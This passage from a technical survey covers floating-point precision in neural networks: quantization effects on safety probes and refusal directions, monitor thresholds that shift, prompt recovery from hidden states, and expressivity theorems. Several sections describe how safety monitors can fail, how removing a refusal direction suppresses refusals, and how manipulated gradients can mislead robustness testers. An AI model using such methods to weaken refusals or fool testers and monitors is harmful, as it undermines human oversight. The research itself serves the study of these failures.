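| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning an NF4 model with a low-rank adapter | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

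Quantization alone barely changed how the probes ranked the prompts, but fine-tuning often made the rankings much worse. Retraining the probes on the fine-tuned models restored nearly all the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without labelled data by fitting a map from the new activations back to the original ones.

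Probes survived 4-bit quantization and most SAE features did not, but the 4-bit methods and the tests both differed. Duan's SAE test compared each feature's activity token by token, and many of those features were weak. A probe combines all the coordinates into one score for a broad property, and AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Small errors in individual coordinates can partly cancel in the sum, and any that remain affect AUC only if they change the order.

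A model can recognize a request as harmful and answer it anyway, so even if a probe still works after quantization, the model may no longer behave safely. Kadadekar found large drops in refusal rates after 4-bit quantization.

### How much a direction moves by chance

To find a model's refusal direction, researchers average its activations on harmful prompts and subtract the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse more often, and removing it suppresses refusals. To check whether quantization has changed the direction, they can calculate it in the original and quantized models and take the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if they point the same way.

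Each direction is estimated from a limited number of prompts, so even a cosine of 0.99 is hard to interpret on its own. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) asks how well two estimates from different prompts would agree if the model had not changed.

Suppose there are n prompts of each kind and d coordinates. Let δ be the true distance between the two class averages, and σ the standard deviation within each class in each coordinate. Split the prompts in half and estimate the direction from each half:

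1. Each estimate is the difference between two averages of n/2 prompts. Its error in each coordinate has variance σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n.
2. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average in the dot product of the two estimates. Its expected value is δ².
3. The errors do not cancel in an estimate's squared length, whose expected value is δ² + 4dσ²/n.
4. The cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths, so its expected value is approximately δ²/(δ² + 4dσ²/n).

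With ρ = δ/σ and k = nρ²/d, this becomes

expected cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 4/k).

Varshney calls this value the noise floor. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose activations have 1,536 coordinates, ρ was 61.3 at the layer where the classes were furthest apart. Varshney compared the original model with quantized versions using 89 prompts of each kind, which gives a k of about 218 and a noise floor of 0.982. Varshney also split the prompts inside each quantized model, because quantization can make the estimate noisier.

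| Version | Cosine with the original direction | Cosine between halves, within the quantized model |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.9999 | 0.9827 |
| INT4 | 0.9647 | 0.9803 |

The INT8 direction agrees with the original far more closely than directions estimated from two halves of the data agree with each other, so Varshney detected no rotation. At INT4, the cosine falls about 0.016 below the model's noise floor, three times the standard deviation between random splits. This is good evidence that the direction rotated. The comparison is also conservative, because each half contains fewer prompts than the full estimate and using the same prompts in both models cancels much of the sampling error.

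The INT4 rotation is about 15 degrees, which may have little practical effect, since the old direction still captures about 96% of the distance between the two class averages in the quantized model. Varshney generated 45,000 answers to test whether the old direction still controls refusals. Varshney reported that removing the direction greatly reduced refusals at every precision tested, but withheld the exact rates because nobody had checked the automatic refusal detector against human judgement.

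The noise floor also makes some published results hard to interpret. A 2025 study by Chhabra and Khalili reported a cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions in a 7-billion-parameter model before and after quantization, but did not give the number of prompts. Varshney applies the measurements from Qwen to that model and estimates a noise floor of 0.958 to 0.984 with 100 prompts of each kind, and 0.996 to 0.998 with 1,024. The reported cosine would be strong evidence of stability if the study used 100 prompts of each kind, but not if it used 1,024.

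### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

A deployed monitor flags requests that score above a threshold, so its accuracy depends on the scores themselves as well as their ranking. Suppose two harmless prompts score 1 and 2, two harmful ones score 3 and 4, and the threshold is 2.5. If quantization adds 2 to every score, the harmful prompts still rank highest and the AUC is still 1. But all four prompts now score above the threshold, so the monitor flags them all and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

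Varshney demonstrated this with artificial data. Shifting every score did not change the AUC, which stayed at 0.804, but it lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Choosing a new threshold raised accuracy to 0.719. Weakening the signal lowered both AUC and accuracy, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. To tell the two problems apart, Varshney recommends plotting the quantized model's scores against the original scores for the same prompts. A shift moves the line up or down, while a weaker signal makes it flatter.

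The artificial data do not show how often quantization shifts a real monitor's scores, but a shift is plausible because some quantization methods add a small offset to each coordinate. Duan's AUC results do not rule out such a shift. Duan also measured how many positive examples the probes detected at a fixed false-alarm rate, but combined the results for quantization and fine-tuning.

All this evidence comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Varshney and the SAE study also simulated quantization by rounding the weights and running the model in ordinary floating point, which leaves out any effects of low-precision arithmetic on the activations.

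### Can a hidden state identify its prompt?

Probes and SAEs can only find information that the activations contain. Many parts of a transformer discard information. Normalization, for instance, gives nearly the same result for (1, 2) and (2, 4). It therefore seems possible for two different prompts to produce identical activations.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in real arithmetic, the function from a prompt to the hidden state at its last token is injective with probability one. This means that no two different prompts up to a given length produce the same last-token hidden state, the vector the model uses to predict the next token. The theorem assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and that training uses gradient descent.

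The proof has three main steps:

1. Take two prompts and consider the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. A transformer with smooth activation functions is real-analytic, which means that this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. A curve in a plane is such a set, because a randomly chosen point has probability zero of landing on it.
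2. The distance is not zero for all weights, since it is possible to choose weights that separate the two prompts. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the exceptional sets for all pairs together still have measure zero.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it does not squash a region with positive volume into a set of measure zero. Training therefore doesn't produce a collision, except with probability zero.

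Many prompts can lead to the same text, so the theorem does not mean that a model's written answer reveals the prompt. It also does not apply to arbitrary input vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, but can be if the inputs are restricted to language.

### Counting the possible states

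The argument about measure zero does not work for machine numbers, because a computer can store only finitely many settings of the weights, and a finite set has measure zero. Every model a computer can store could therefore be among the exceptions the theorem ignores. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) similarly argues that the proof needs training to update real-valued weights smoothly, while floating-point updates move between points on a finite grid.

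The map from prompts to hidden states cannot be injective for long prompts, because there are more prompts than states. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, which allows at most 2^65536 different states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^m, or about 2^(15.61 × m), prompts of m tokens. At m = 4,199 this exceeds 2^65536, so at least two prompts must share a state, whatever the weights are. With 8-bit coordinates this happens at 2,100 tokens, and with 4-bit coordinates at 1,050. Many current models accept prompts of more than 100,000 tokens.

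In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues also start from the fact that a transformer works with a finite number of bits.

The count proves that collisions exist but does not show how to find one. Nearly all sequences of 4,199 tokens are gibberish, so there may be no collision between two texts that a person would write. The argument also applies only to the last hidden state. If someone stores the state at every position, each new token adds 65,536 bits of storage and only about 16 bits of text.

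### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. They then took ten prompts whose states were especially close to those of other prompts, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs in each of two models.

These tests are good evidence that ordinary prompts rarely collide, but they cannot confirm the theorem for every prompt. With 2^65536 possible states, random tests of this size would almost certainly find no collisions even if an enormous number existed.

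In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001, about one bfloat16 rounding step for a single coordinate between 0.125 and 0.25. A change in batch size could shift a state by that much, so two states can differ without being reliably distinguishable. The smallest distances were much larger in later layers.

Quantizing the weights did not produce collisions either. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 1.27 in float32, 2.28 with FP4 weights and 6.60 with INT8 weights. Nikolaou and colleagues say that quantization more than doubled the smallest distances, but with FP4 weights the increase was only 79% for this model and 54% for Mistral-7B. They also did not adjust for vector length, so some of the increase could reflect larger activations rather than better separation.

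Rounding the activations is a harder test, because it reduces the number of possible states. Von Strauss ran Llama and Qwen models in bfloat16 on up to 100,000 texts and found no two identical states. Rounding the stored states to 8 bits produced no identical pairs either, but rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 in Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in the deeper layers.

Von Strauss also gives a condition that rules out such collisions. If the quantization step is s, rounding moves each coordinate by at most s/2, and so moves a vector of d coordinates by at most √d × s/2. Two states at least m apart therefore remain different if

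s < m/√d.

With 4,096 coordinates, the step must be less than 1/64 of the smallest distance between states. Von Strauss used one scale per layer, set by the largest coordinate, so the outliers that Elhage and colleagues studied make the step larger and the condition harder to meet. The collisions at 4 bits occurred in layers that failed the condition. However, von Strauss estimated the smallest distance from the closest 1% of states instead of using the true minimum, so the comparison supports the condition but doesn't guarantee that any layer is free of collisions.

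### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also describe an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries different tokens until one produces a matching state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position, using gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

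SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered all 50 test prompts, each 10 tokens long, from FP4 versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

SipIt finds the right token at each position, even without an exact match, if the error in the observed state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce. This version of the guarantee can apply to a deployed network if someone measures that distance and bounds the rounding error.

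Recovering a prompt from the last state alone is much harder. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

These results matter for privacy because servers often store or transmit hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recommends that last-layer states be considered as sensitive as the original text, since even an imperfect reconstruction can reveal names or medical terms. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes any system that stores or quantizes hidden states as handling a functionally lossless copy of the user's input. This claim is too strong for a single state rounded to 4 bits, given the 1,713 collisions. But only a small fraction of the texts collided, so coarse rounding does not reliably protect privacy.

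## Which theorems about what networks can represent still hold?

The injectivity theorem fails for long prompts because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. The same limit often helps expressivity theorems, which are about what functions some network of a given kind can compute. A finite format allows only finitely many inputs, so a network can in principle get every one exactly right.

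The best-known expressivity result is the universal approximation theorem. Take a continuous function f on a closed, bounded region, an allowed error δ above zero, and a continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. Then some network g with one hidden layer satisfies

|g(x) − f(x)| < δ

for every x in the region. The theorem does not limit the number of neurons or say how to find the weights.

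### Where the proof needs real numbers

For ReLU and a single input, one proof builds f out of steps. The difference

ReLU(k(x − a)) − ReLU(k(x − a) − 1)

is 0 up to x = a, rises to 1 over a distance of 1/k, and then stays at 1. Adding many such steps, each multiplied by a suitable height, gives a staircase close to f. A smaller δ needs more steps and a larger k.

In real arithmetic, k can be as large and the steps as narrow as the proof requires. In float16, no weight can exceed 65,504, and there are only 1,024 values from 0.5 up to 1. Rounding can also remove a step. When x is well past a, the two ReLU outputs are large numbers that must differ by exactly 1. With k = 4096, a = 0 and x = 0.75, the first ReLU gives 3072 and the second should give 3071. Float16 values of that size are 2 apart, so 3071 rounds to 3072 and the difference is 0 instead of 1.

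Proofs of stronger versions break in similar ways. One of them computes the smaller of two numbers with the subnetwork

½(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)),

and Hwang and colleagues point out that rounding makes this formula wrong. In bfloat16, with x = 1 and y = 0.001, both x + y and x − y round to 1, so the result is 0 instead of 0.001. Another proof multiplies a neuron's output by a number that can grow as δ shrinks, and that number eventually overflows.

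A broken proof does not make the theorem false, but it means that floating-point networks need a proof of their own.

### A linear network that was not linear

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) gave an early sign that machine arithmetic could add to what a network computes. In real arithmetic, a network with no activation functions can only be a linear classifier, however many layers it has, because multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product. When OpenAI trained such a network on MNIST with backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients, the network reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on the test images.

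The experiment exploited underflow. The smallest positive normal number in float32 is 2^-126, or about 10^-38. TensorFlow, the software OpenAI used, replaced smaller results with zero in every operation except matrix multiplication. Call the smallest normal number m, and let a = 0.4m, b = 0.5m and c = 1/m. Then:

- (a + b) × c = 0, because a + b = 0.9m is below m and becomes zero.
- a × c + b × c = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, because neither product is small.

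In real arithmetic both expressions equal 0.9. Since the distributive law fails, the layers no longer collapse into one.

OpenAI's network divided the output of its first layer by 2^125 and multiplied by 2^125 at the end. Any value between −0.5 and 0.5 fell below m in magnitude after the division and became zero, while values outside that range did not. The division therefore acted as an activation function that is flat around zero.

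Backpropagation could not use this, because it computes gradients as if the division were an ordinary linear step. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from how the loss responds to random changes in the weights. The same network then reached over 99% accuracy on the training images and 96.7% on the test images. The jump in training accuracy is good evidence that the network was no longer linear, but the effect depends on software that discards subnormal numbers.

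### Matching every rounded function

Hwang and colleagues proved a much more general result, which needs no special treatment of tiny numbers. For any function f of d real inputs, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network that outputs f(x) rounded to the nearest floating-point value for every floating-point input x between −1 and 1. No network using the same format can be more accurate, because it can output only numbers that the format contains.

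Their theorem also covers interval analysis, which some verifiers use. Earlier researchers had proved an interval universal approximation theorem for real arithmetic, which says that some network approximates f and that interval analysis of it gives bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box of inputs. In floating point, these bounds can be exact.

The theorem concerns the choice of network. In the earlier example with two ReLU neurons, plain intervals gave too low a bound on the margin. If the inputs are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the theorem guarantees that there is another network with the same rounded outputs for which plain intervals find the true minimum margin.

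| | Real arithmetic | Floating-point arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Target functions | Continuous | Any, after rounding to the format |
| Error in the output | As small as desired | None |
| Error in the interval bounds | As small as desired | None |
| Activation that returns its input unchanged (the identity) | Theorem fails | Theorem holds |
| Activation that is constant over the format's whole finite range and rises only beyond it | Theorem holds | Theorem fails |

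Exact interval bounds are impossible in real arithmetic even for some simple piecewise linear functions, because a network's bounds would have to be exact on infinitely many boxes. Finite precision can also remove a guarantee that holds in real arithmetic, as the last row of the table shows. A real-arithmetic network can use enormous weights to reach the region where the activation in that row rises, but floating-point arithmetic has no finite numbers in that region.

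The theorem holds for ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and several other common activations. It assumes that the computer adds from left to right, rounds to nearest, and computes each activation as accurately as the format allows.

### How rounding builds the function

A small example makes the identity result plausible. Suppose a network's first layer adds 256 to the input x and its second layer subtracts 256. In real arithmetic, the network returns x. In bfloat16, the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so the first layer gives 256 for every x from 0 to 1, and 258 for every x above 1 and up to 2. After the subtraction, the outputs are 0 and 2, so the network computes a step function without an activation function.

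The proof uses rounding in this way to squeeze a range of inputs onto a single value, and then builds up the target in stages:

1. For each floating-point number z, it constructs a network that outputs a constant K for inputs up to z and 0 above it, and another for inputs from z upwards.
2. It combines these steps into an indicator for a box, which outputs K inside the box and 0 outside. To test many coordinates at once, the network adds up how many of them are in range. In bfloat16, a running total of ones sticks at 256, so for inputs with more coordinates the network counts in several layers.
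3. It adds the indicators of all the boxes inside a set and applies another threshold, which gives an indicator for the set. The number of terms can be astronomical, but the total need not overflow, because repeated additions eventually stop changing it.
4. It lists the values in the format in order, z₁ < z₂ < …, and takes the set of inputs where the target is at least z₁, the set where it is at least z₂, and so on. For each set that contains x, the network adds the gap between that value and the one before. The gaps add up to the target value.

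The interval bounds are exact because these sets are nested. The indicator of a set has the interval [K, K] if the box of inputs lies inside the set, and [0, K] if the box only partly overlaps it. The lower bound is therefore the sum of the gaps up to the smallest target value in the box, and the upper bound is the sum of the gaps up to the largest.

This amounts to a lookup table written as a network, so it is very large. Bfloat16 has 32,513 numbers from −1 to 1, which gives about 529 million intervals even for a single input. With pixel values in that range, there are roughly 10^3537 possible 28-by-28 images. Hwang and colleagues implemented the construction in Python, but nobody could build it for an image classifier. The theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't establish whether a network of practical size would do or whether training would find it.

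The theorem also implies that if any floating-point classifier is robust around a set of inputs, some network makes the same predictions there, and interval analysis can prove that network robust. Hwang and colleagues note that ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones stay below 63%. Their theorem rules out the explanation that no provably robust network can represent a better classifier, but network size and training remain possible causes of the gap.

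The identity case implies that a program made only of floating-point additions, multiplications and constants, with no branches or loops, can reproduce any program that always halts, takes finite floating-point inputs, and returns finite or infinite floating-point values.

### Detecting the order of tokens

Some expressivity theorems describe what a network cannot do, and rounding can overturn those too. Attention computes a weighted sum over tokens. In real arithmetic the order of a sum makes no difference, so if every token can attend to every other, shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way, a property called permutation equivariance. Designers who want the order to matter usually add positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position.

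Park, Park and Hwang (2026) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* that floating-point transformers can detect token order without positional encoding. For example, an attention layer might use a format with four significand bits, such as the E4M3 version of FP8, assign the value 1.125 to token A and 1.25 to each of tokens B and C, and add the values from left to right.

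| Order | After two tokens | Final sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.375, rounded to 2.5 | 3.75 |
| B, A, C | 2.375, rounded to 2.5 | 3.75 |
| B, C, A | 2.5 | 3.625, rounded to 3.5 |

The exact sum is 3.625 in every case. The computed sum is 3.5 only when A comes last, so later layers can detect when it does. A transformer can run the same test for each token in every group of three. Which token comes last in each group determines the whole order, apart from the order of the first two tokens.

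The first two tokens remain indistinguishable because x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₁ round to the same number. If all the tokens are different, this is the only symmetry left, so a floating-point transformer can represent any function for which swapping the first two tokens only swaps their outputs.

Most language models already break the full symmetry in real arithmetic, because they process each token using only the tokens before it. The result matters more for models without that restriction, such as those that process unordered sets. Their designers may treat the symmetry as guaranteed, but it can fail in floating point.

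### Counting repeated tokens

Rounding also reduces what networks can represent. To compute a permutation-equivariant function, a transformer must use, at each position, the token there and the number of times each token appears in the whole input. The natural way to count a token is to add a fixed value for each copy.

The other FP8 format, E5M2, has three significand bits. Adding 1.25 repeatedly in this format gives

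1.25, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 16, 16, …

The total is different for each count up to 11, then stops growing at 16 because the representable numbers above 16 are 4 apart. Adding 1 instead would be worse, since the total would stop growing at 8.

Eleven distinguishable counts are enough for an input of up to 22 tokens. If only one kind of token reaches 16, the transformer can find its count by subtracting the other counts from the input length. If two kinds reach 16, there must be exactly 11 of each.

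For longer inputs, this can fail whatever values the layer uses. Park and colleagues prove that every left-to-right sum the transformer can form is the same for 12 copies of A followed by 24 of B as for 11 copies of A followed by 25 of B, because the additions stop changing the total before the extra copy could matter. The transformer must therefore give A the same output in both inputs, and likewise B. It cannot, for instance, report whether the number of A's is even, although that answer does not depend on the tokens' order.

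Floating-point transformers with p stored significand bits can represent every permutation-equivariant function on sequences of up to 6 × 2^p − 2 tokens, but not every such function on sequences of 9 × 2^p tokens or more. The theorems do not cover the lengths in between.

| Format | All such functions up to | Some impossible from |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 (E5M2) | 22 tokens | 36 tokens |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 46 tokens | 72 tokens |
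| bfloat16 | 766 tokens | 1,152 tokens |
| float16 | 6,142 tokens | 9,216 tokens |
| float32 | 50,331,646 tokens | 75,497,472 tokens |

Real-arithmetic transformers have no such dependence on length. (What a fixed number of bits does to the kinds of problem a transformer can solve as inputs grow is a separate question, which complexity theory addresses.)

The bfloat16 limits assume that the computer adds one term at a time and rounds to bfloat16 after each addition. This would be a concern for models that read 100,000 tokens, but GPUs usually keep the running total in a longer format and add in groups, which can prevent this failure. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the danger of low-precision totals than about any deployed language model.

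Positional encoding can also lose information. The usual method adds a position vector to each token's vector. This is reversible in real arithmetic, but in bfloat16, adding 1 to either 0.001 or 0.002 gives 1, so the two inputs become identical. Park and colleagues prove that adding any nonzero constant merges some pair of floating-point numbers. Storing the position in an extra coordinate avoids the loss, and a transformer can then represent every function from floating-point sequences to floating-point sequences. The loss is probably minor in a language model, because only the token vectors in its vocabulary need to stay distinct, and training can space those out.

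### Other summation orders and inexact activations

The results so far depend on left-to-right addition and, where they involve smooth functions such as the exponential, on correct rounding. Real GPUs often provide neither. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) removes both assumptions for ordinary feedforward networks. It shows that, for any fixed summation order, four layers are enough to represent every function from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs. The inputs can come from almost the whole range of the format, not just from −1 to 1. Unlike the theorem of Hwang and colleagues, this result covers individual inputs but not interval bounds.

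The summation order still has to be fixed before anyone chooses the weights, because the theorem provides a correct network for each order but not a single network that is correct for all of them. If a server changes its summation order with the batch size, a network built for one order could compute a different function under another.

The theorem holds even if the implementation of the activation function is off by up to 10 units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. This allowance is realistic. For inputs between 0 and 8, the paper reports maximum errors of 2 units for GELU in float16 and 9 in float32, and at most 3 for Swish and Mish in either format. This version of the theorem needs at least seven stored significand bits, so it covers bfloat16 and formats with longer significands. Shorter formats have so few values that a lookup table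 can supply correctly rounded activations.

The same paper identifies a condition that every universal network must meet. For any two different inputs, some neuron in the first layer must be able to give different outputs. Otherwise the later layers receive the same values for both inputs, and the network gives both the same output. With mild extra requirements, the condition is also sufficient for universality.

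Correctly rounded cosine fails the test, although the classical theorem covers it because it is not a polynomial. The network has to separate 0 from the smallest positive number, which is about 10^-45 in float32. A neuron could multiply its input by a huge weight, but then larger inputs in the permitted range would overflow. With a smaller weight, the two inputs stay different after the bias is added only if the bias is very close to zero, and then the cosine of both values rounds to 1. The bell-shaped function e^(−x²/2) and the hyperbolic cosine fail for the same reason.

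This failure is narrow, since few applications need to distinguish 0 from 10^-45. But it shows that the floating-point theorem is not simply stronger than the classical one, because each covers activations that the other excludes.

### Gradients that do not match the function

In real arithmetic, a differentiable function determines its gradient, so the two cannot be chosen independently. A network that computes x² has the gradient 2x, whatever its weights. Classical theorems show that a network can approximate a function and its gradient at the same time.

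Software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which works backwards through the network, multiplying the derivatives of its steps and rounding each product. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, show that because of this rounding, the computed gradient need not match the function the network outputs. For almost any choice of output values and any separate choice of gradients with respect to the input, some seven-layer network produces both. For example, a network that outputs x² could have a computed gradient of zero everywhere, or of −2x.

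The construction places two networks side by side and adds their outputs:

- One produces the chosen values. In the backward pass, small weights shrink its gradient until it underflows to zero, while the biases keep its forward output intact.
- The other outputs zero for every input. Its backward pass identifies the input and returns the chosen gradient.

A second theorem shows that, in floating-point arithmetic, a single network can make the computed gradient of the loss with respect to the input depend on the loss derivative, y, in almost any way, provided that reversing the sign of y reverses the sign of the gradient. In exact arithmetic, the chain rule makes this gradient equal to y times the gradient of the network, so doubling y doubles it. But suppose the backward pass in float32 multiplies y by 2^-125 and then by 2^125. If y = 1, the result is 1. If y = 2^-30, the result is 0, because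 the first product, 2^-155, underflows to zero. The construction uses more elaborate versions of this effect and needs many more layers, at least 535 in bfloat16.

These theorems remove the assumption that a computed gradient is the derivative of the function the network computes. They still assume a fixed order of operations, and the networks are again lookup tables of impractical size. The paper includes an implementation of the main parts for ReLU, which confirmed that they work. It suggests that manipulated gradients could protect a model against attacks that follow gradients to find a harmful input. Such gradients could also mislead an honest tester who uses these attacks to search for weaknesses, so a failed gradient-based attack is weak evidence that a network from an untrusted supplier is robust.

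## How does a fixed number of bits limit what transformers can compute?

The networks of Hwang and colleagues take inputs of a fixed size, so a large enough network can store every answer and match any rounded function. Complexity theorists have a harder requirement, that a single model work on inputs of every length. No finite table can store the answers for all of those inputs, so the number of bits limits what the model can compute.

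### Transformers as recognizers of strings

To compare transformers with other models of computation, theorists usually treat them as devices that accept or reject strings. In the set-up described in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), the transformer reads a string of symbols, computes a probability from its vector at the last position, and accepts the string if the probability is at least one half. The transformer's language is the set of strings it accepts. For example, the parity language contains every string of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. The string can have any length n, although real models have a maximum input length.

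What a transformer can recognize depends on how many bits each number has:

- With unlimited precision, one activation could hold an entire string in its digits, which most theorists consider unrealistic.
- With logarithmic precision, the number of bits grows in proportion to log n. Ten bits are enough to count to about a thousand, and 20 to about a million.
- With constant precision, the format is the same for every length, as it is on real hardware.

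A transformer can compute majority, which is whether more than half of the symbols in a string are 1s, by giving each symbol the same attention weight and comparing the average with 0.5. In a string of 1,001 symbols, 501 ones give an average of about 0.5005 and 500 ones give about 0.4995. Both round to 0.5 in bfloat16, so the comparison can't distinguish the two cases. Longer strings need more bits, roughly log₂ n for a string of n symbols.

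### Two classes of circuits

Theorists describe these limits using circuits of logic gates. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each input length n. In the class AC0, the depth stays constant as n grows, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially. The gates are NOT gates and AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

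TC0 circuits can compute majority and parity, but AC0 circuits can't compute either. To compute parity, a TC0 circuit can use majority gates padded with constant inputs to test, for every k in parallel, whether the string has at least k ones. With three inputs, the number of ones is odd if there is at least one but not at least two, or if there are three.

According to results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, softmax transformers with constant precision recognize only languages in AC0, and those with logarithmic precision recognize only languages in TC0. Averaging n numbers accurately requires counting, which requires majority gates. Both limits are essentially exact if the model's vectors may also grow longer with n. For a single model of fixed size, constant precision is much more restrictive.

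### When attention weights round to zero

If an attention head attends equally to n tokens, softmax gives each a weight of 1/n. In a fixed-precision format, that weight rounds to zero when n is large enough. The smallest positive number in the FP8 format E4M3 is 2^-9, and 1/1024 is exactly halfway between that and zero, so 1/1024 rounds to zero. From 1,024 tokens onwards, every weight is zero and the head outputs zero whatever the tokens are. In float16 this happens at about 34 million tokens. In bfloat16, which has a much wider range, it would take 2^134 tokens, but the loss of accuracy in the majority example appears at about a thousand.

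*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) determines exactly what transformers can still compute with constant precision, ordinary softmax attention, no positional encoding, and strict masking, which means each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself. Under these assumptions, softmax can give nonzero weight to only a limited number of positions.

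A transformer can still detect whether a symbol has occurred, even when it has occurred so often that the attention weights round to zero. Suppose the format can represent a weight of 1 but rounds 1/2 to zero, and the transformer has to report at each position whether an "a" occurred earlier.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The symbol here is "a" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
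| Layer 1 finds an earlier "a" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both rows above are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 finds an earlier 1 in the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer finds something | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Layer 1 is wrong at positions 4 and 5 because two earlier a's split the attention weight, and both halves round to zero. Because of this rounding, only a few positions can have a 1 in the third row. Layer 2 attends to those few positions, so its weights don't round to zero, and the last row is correct everywhere.

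### An exact match with temporal logic

Li and Cotterell prove that these transformers recognize exactly the languages that a small temporal logic can define. Its formulas combine statements such as "the symbol here is a" using "and", "not" and one other operator, "at some earlier position". Each formula is evaluated from just beyond the end of the string. For example, a formula can define the strings that contain a, b and c in that order, possibly with other symbols between them, by stating that there is a c at some earlier position, a b somewhere before that c, and an a somewhere before that b.

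The logic can also define the strings that start with "a", since these have an "a" with nothing before it. It can't define the strings that end with "a", because it has no operator for "immediately before".

An equivalent description uses finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of states. The transformer can recognize a language exactly when the smallest automaton for it never returns to a state it has left. An automaton that checks the first symbol moves once, to "yes" or "no", and stays there. Checking the last symbol or parity requires switching back and forth between states as the automaton reads, so the transformer can't do either.

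Li and Cotterell trained small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols from 12 languages and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. For comparison, they trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. The table gives the best accuracy among 15 runs for four of the languages.

| Language | Definable in the logic | Transformer | LSTM |
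|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a given symbol | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Ends with a given symbol | No | 64.8% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets, at most two deep | No | 83.4% | 100% |
| Even number of 1s (parity) | No | 52.1% | 100% |

The transformers reached 100% on all five languages inside the class and on none of the seven outside it. These results closely match the theory, but they don't confirm the mechanism in the proof, because the models ran in float32 and the strings were short enough that no attention weight rounded to zero. Something else must have caused the failures. Perhaps training tends to find only the simplest rules.

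### Adding rotary position encoding

Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). Before comparing two tokens, attention rotates their vectors by angles proportional to their positions, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) extends the logical characterization to transformers that use RoPE.

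If every rotation repeats after a whole number of positions, the transformer gains only the ability to test a position's remainder after division, for example whether the position is even. It can then recognize strings of even length, or "ab" repeated any number of times. It still cannot compute parity, which requires counting 1s rather than positions.

Conventional RoPE's rotations, by contrast, never repeat exactly. One component turns by 1 radian per position, and a full turn is 2π radians, an irrational number. An attention head can use this component to attend to the token a fixed number of positions back, but only in sequences up to some length. The target token gets the highest score, and a token n places away from it gets a score proportional to cos(n). Since 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, cos(44) is about 0.9998, which rounds to 1 in bfloat16, so the two tokens get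 the same score. In float32 this first happens at n = 710. Real models combine many components with different speeds, which helps to separate such pairs.

In experiments, transformers with specially chosen periodic rotations reached perfect accuracy up to length 500 on both even length and repeated "ab". None of the conventional RoPE settings that Jerad and colleagues tried did so. Conventional RoPE usually helped transformers recognize the last symbol but made recognizing the first harder. On the first-symbol task, transformers stayed perfect up to an average length of 470 without positional encoding, compared with 147 to 403 with conventional RoPE.

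A periodic version of the older sinusoidal encoding has the same theoretical power as periodic RoPE, but transformers trained with it scored 50% on both periodic languages. Training did not produce the weights that the theorem guarantees exist.

### What one bit can cost

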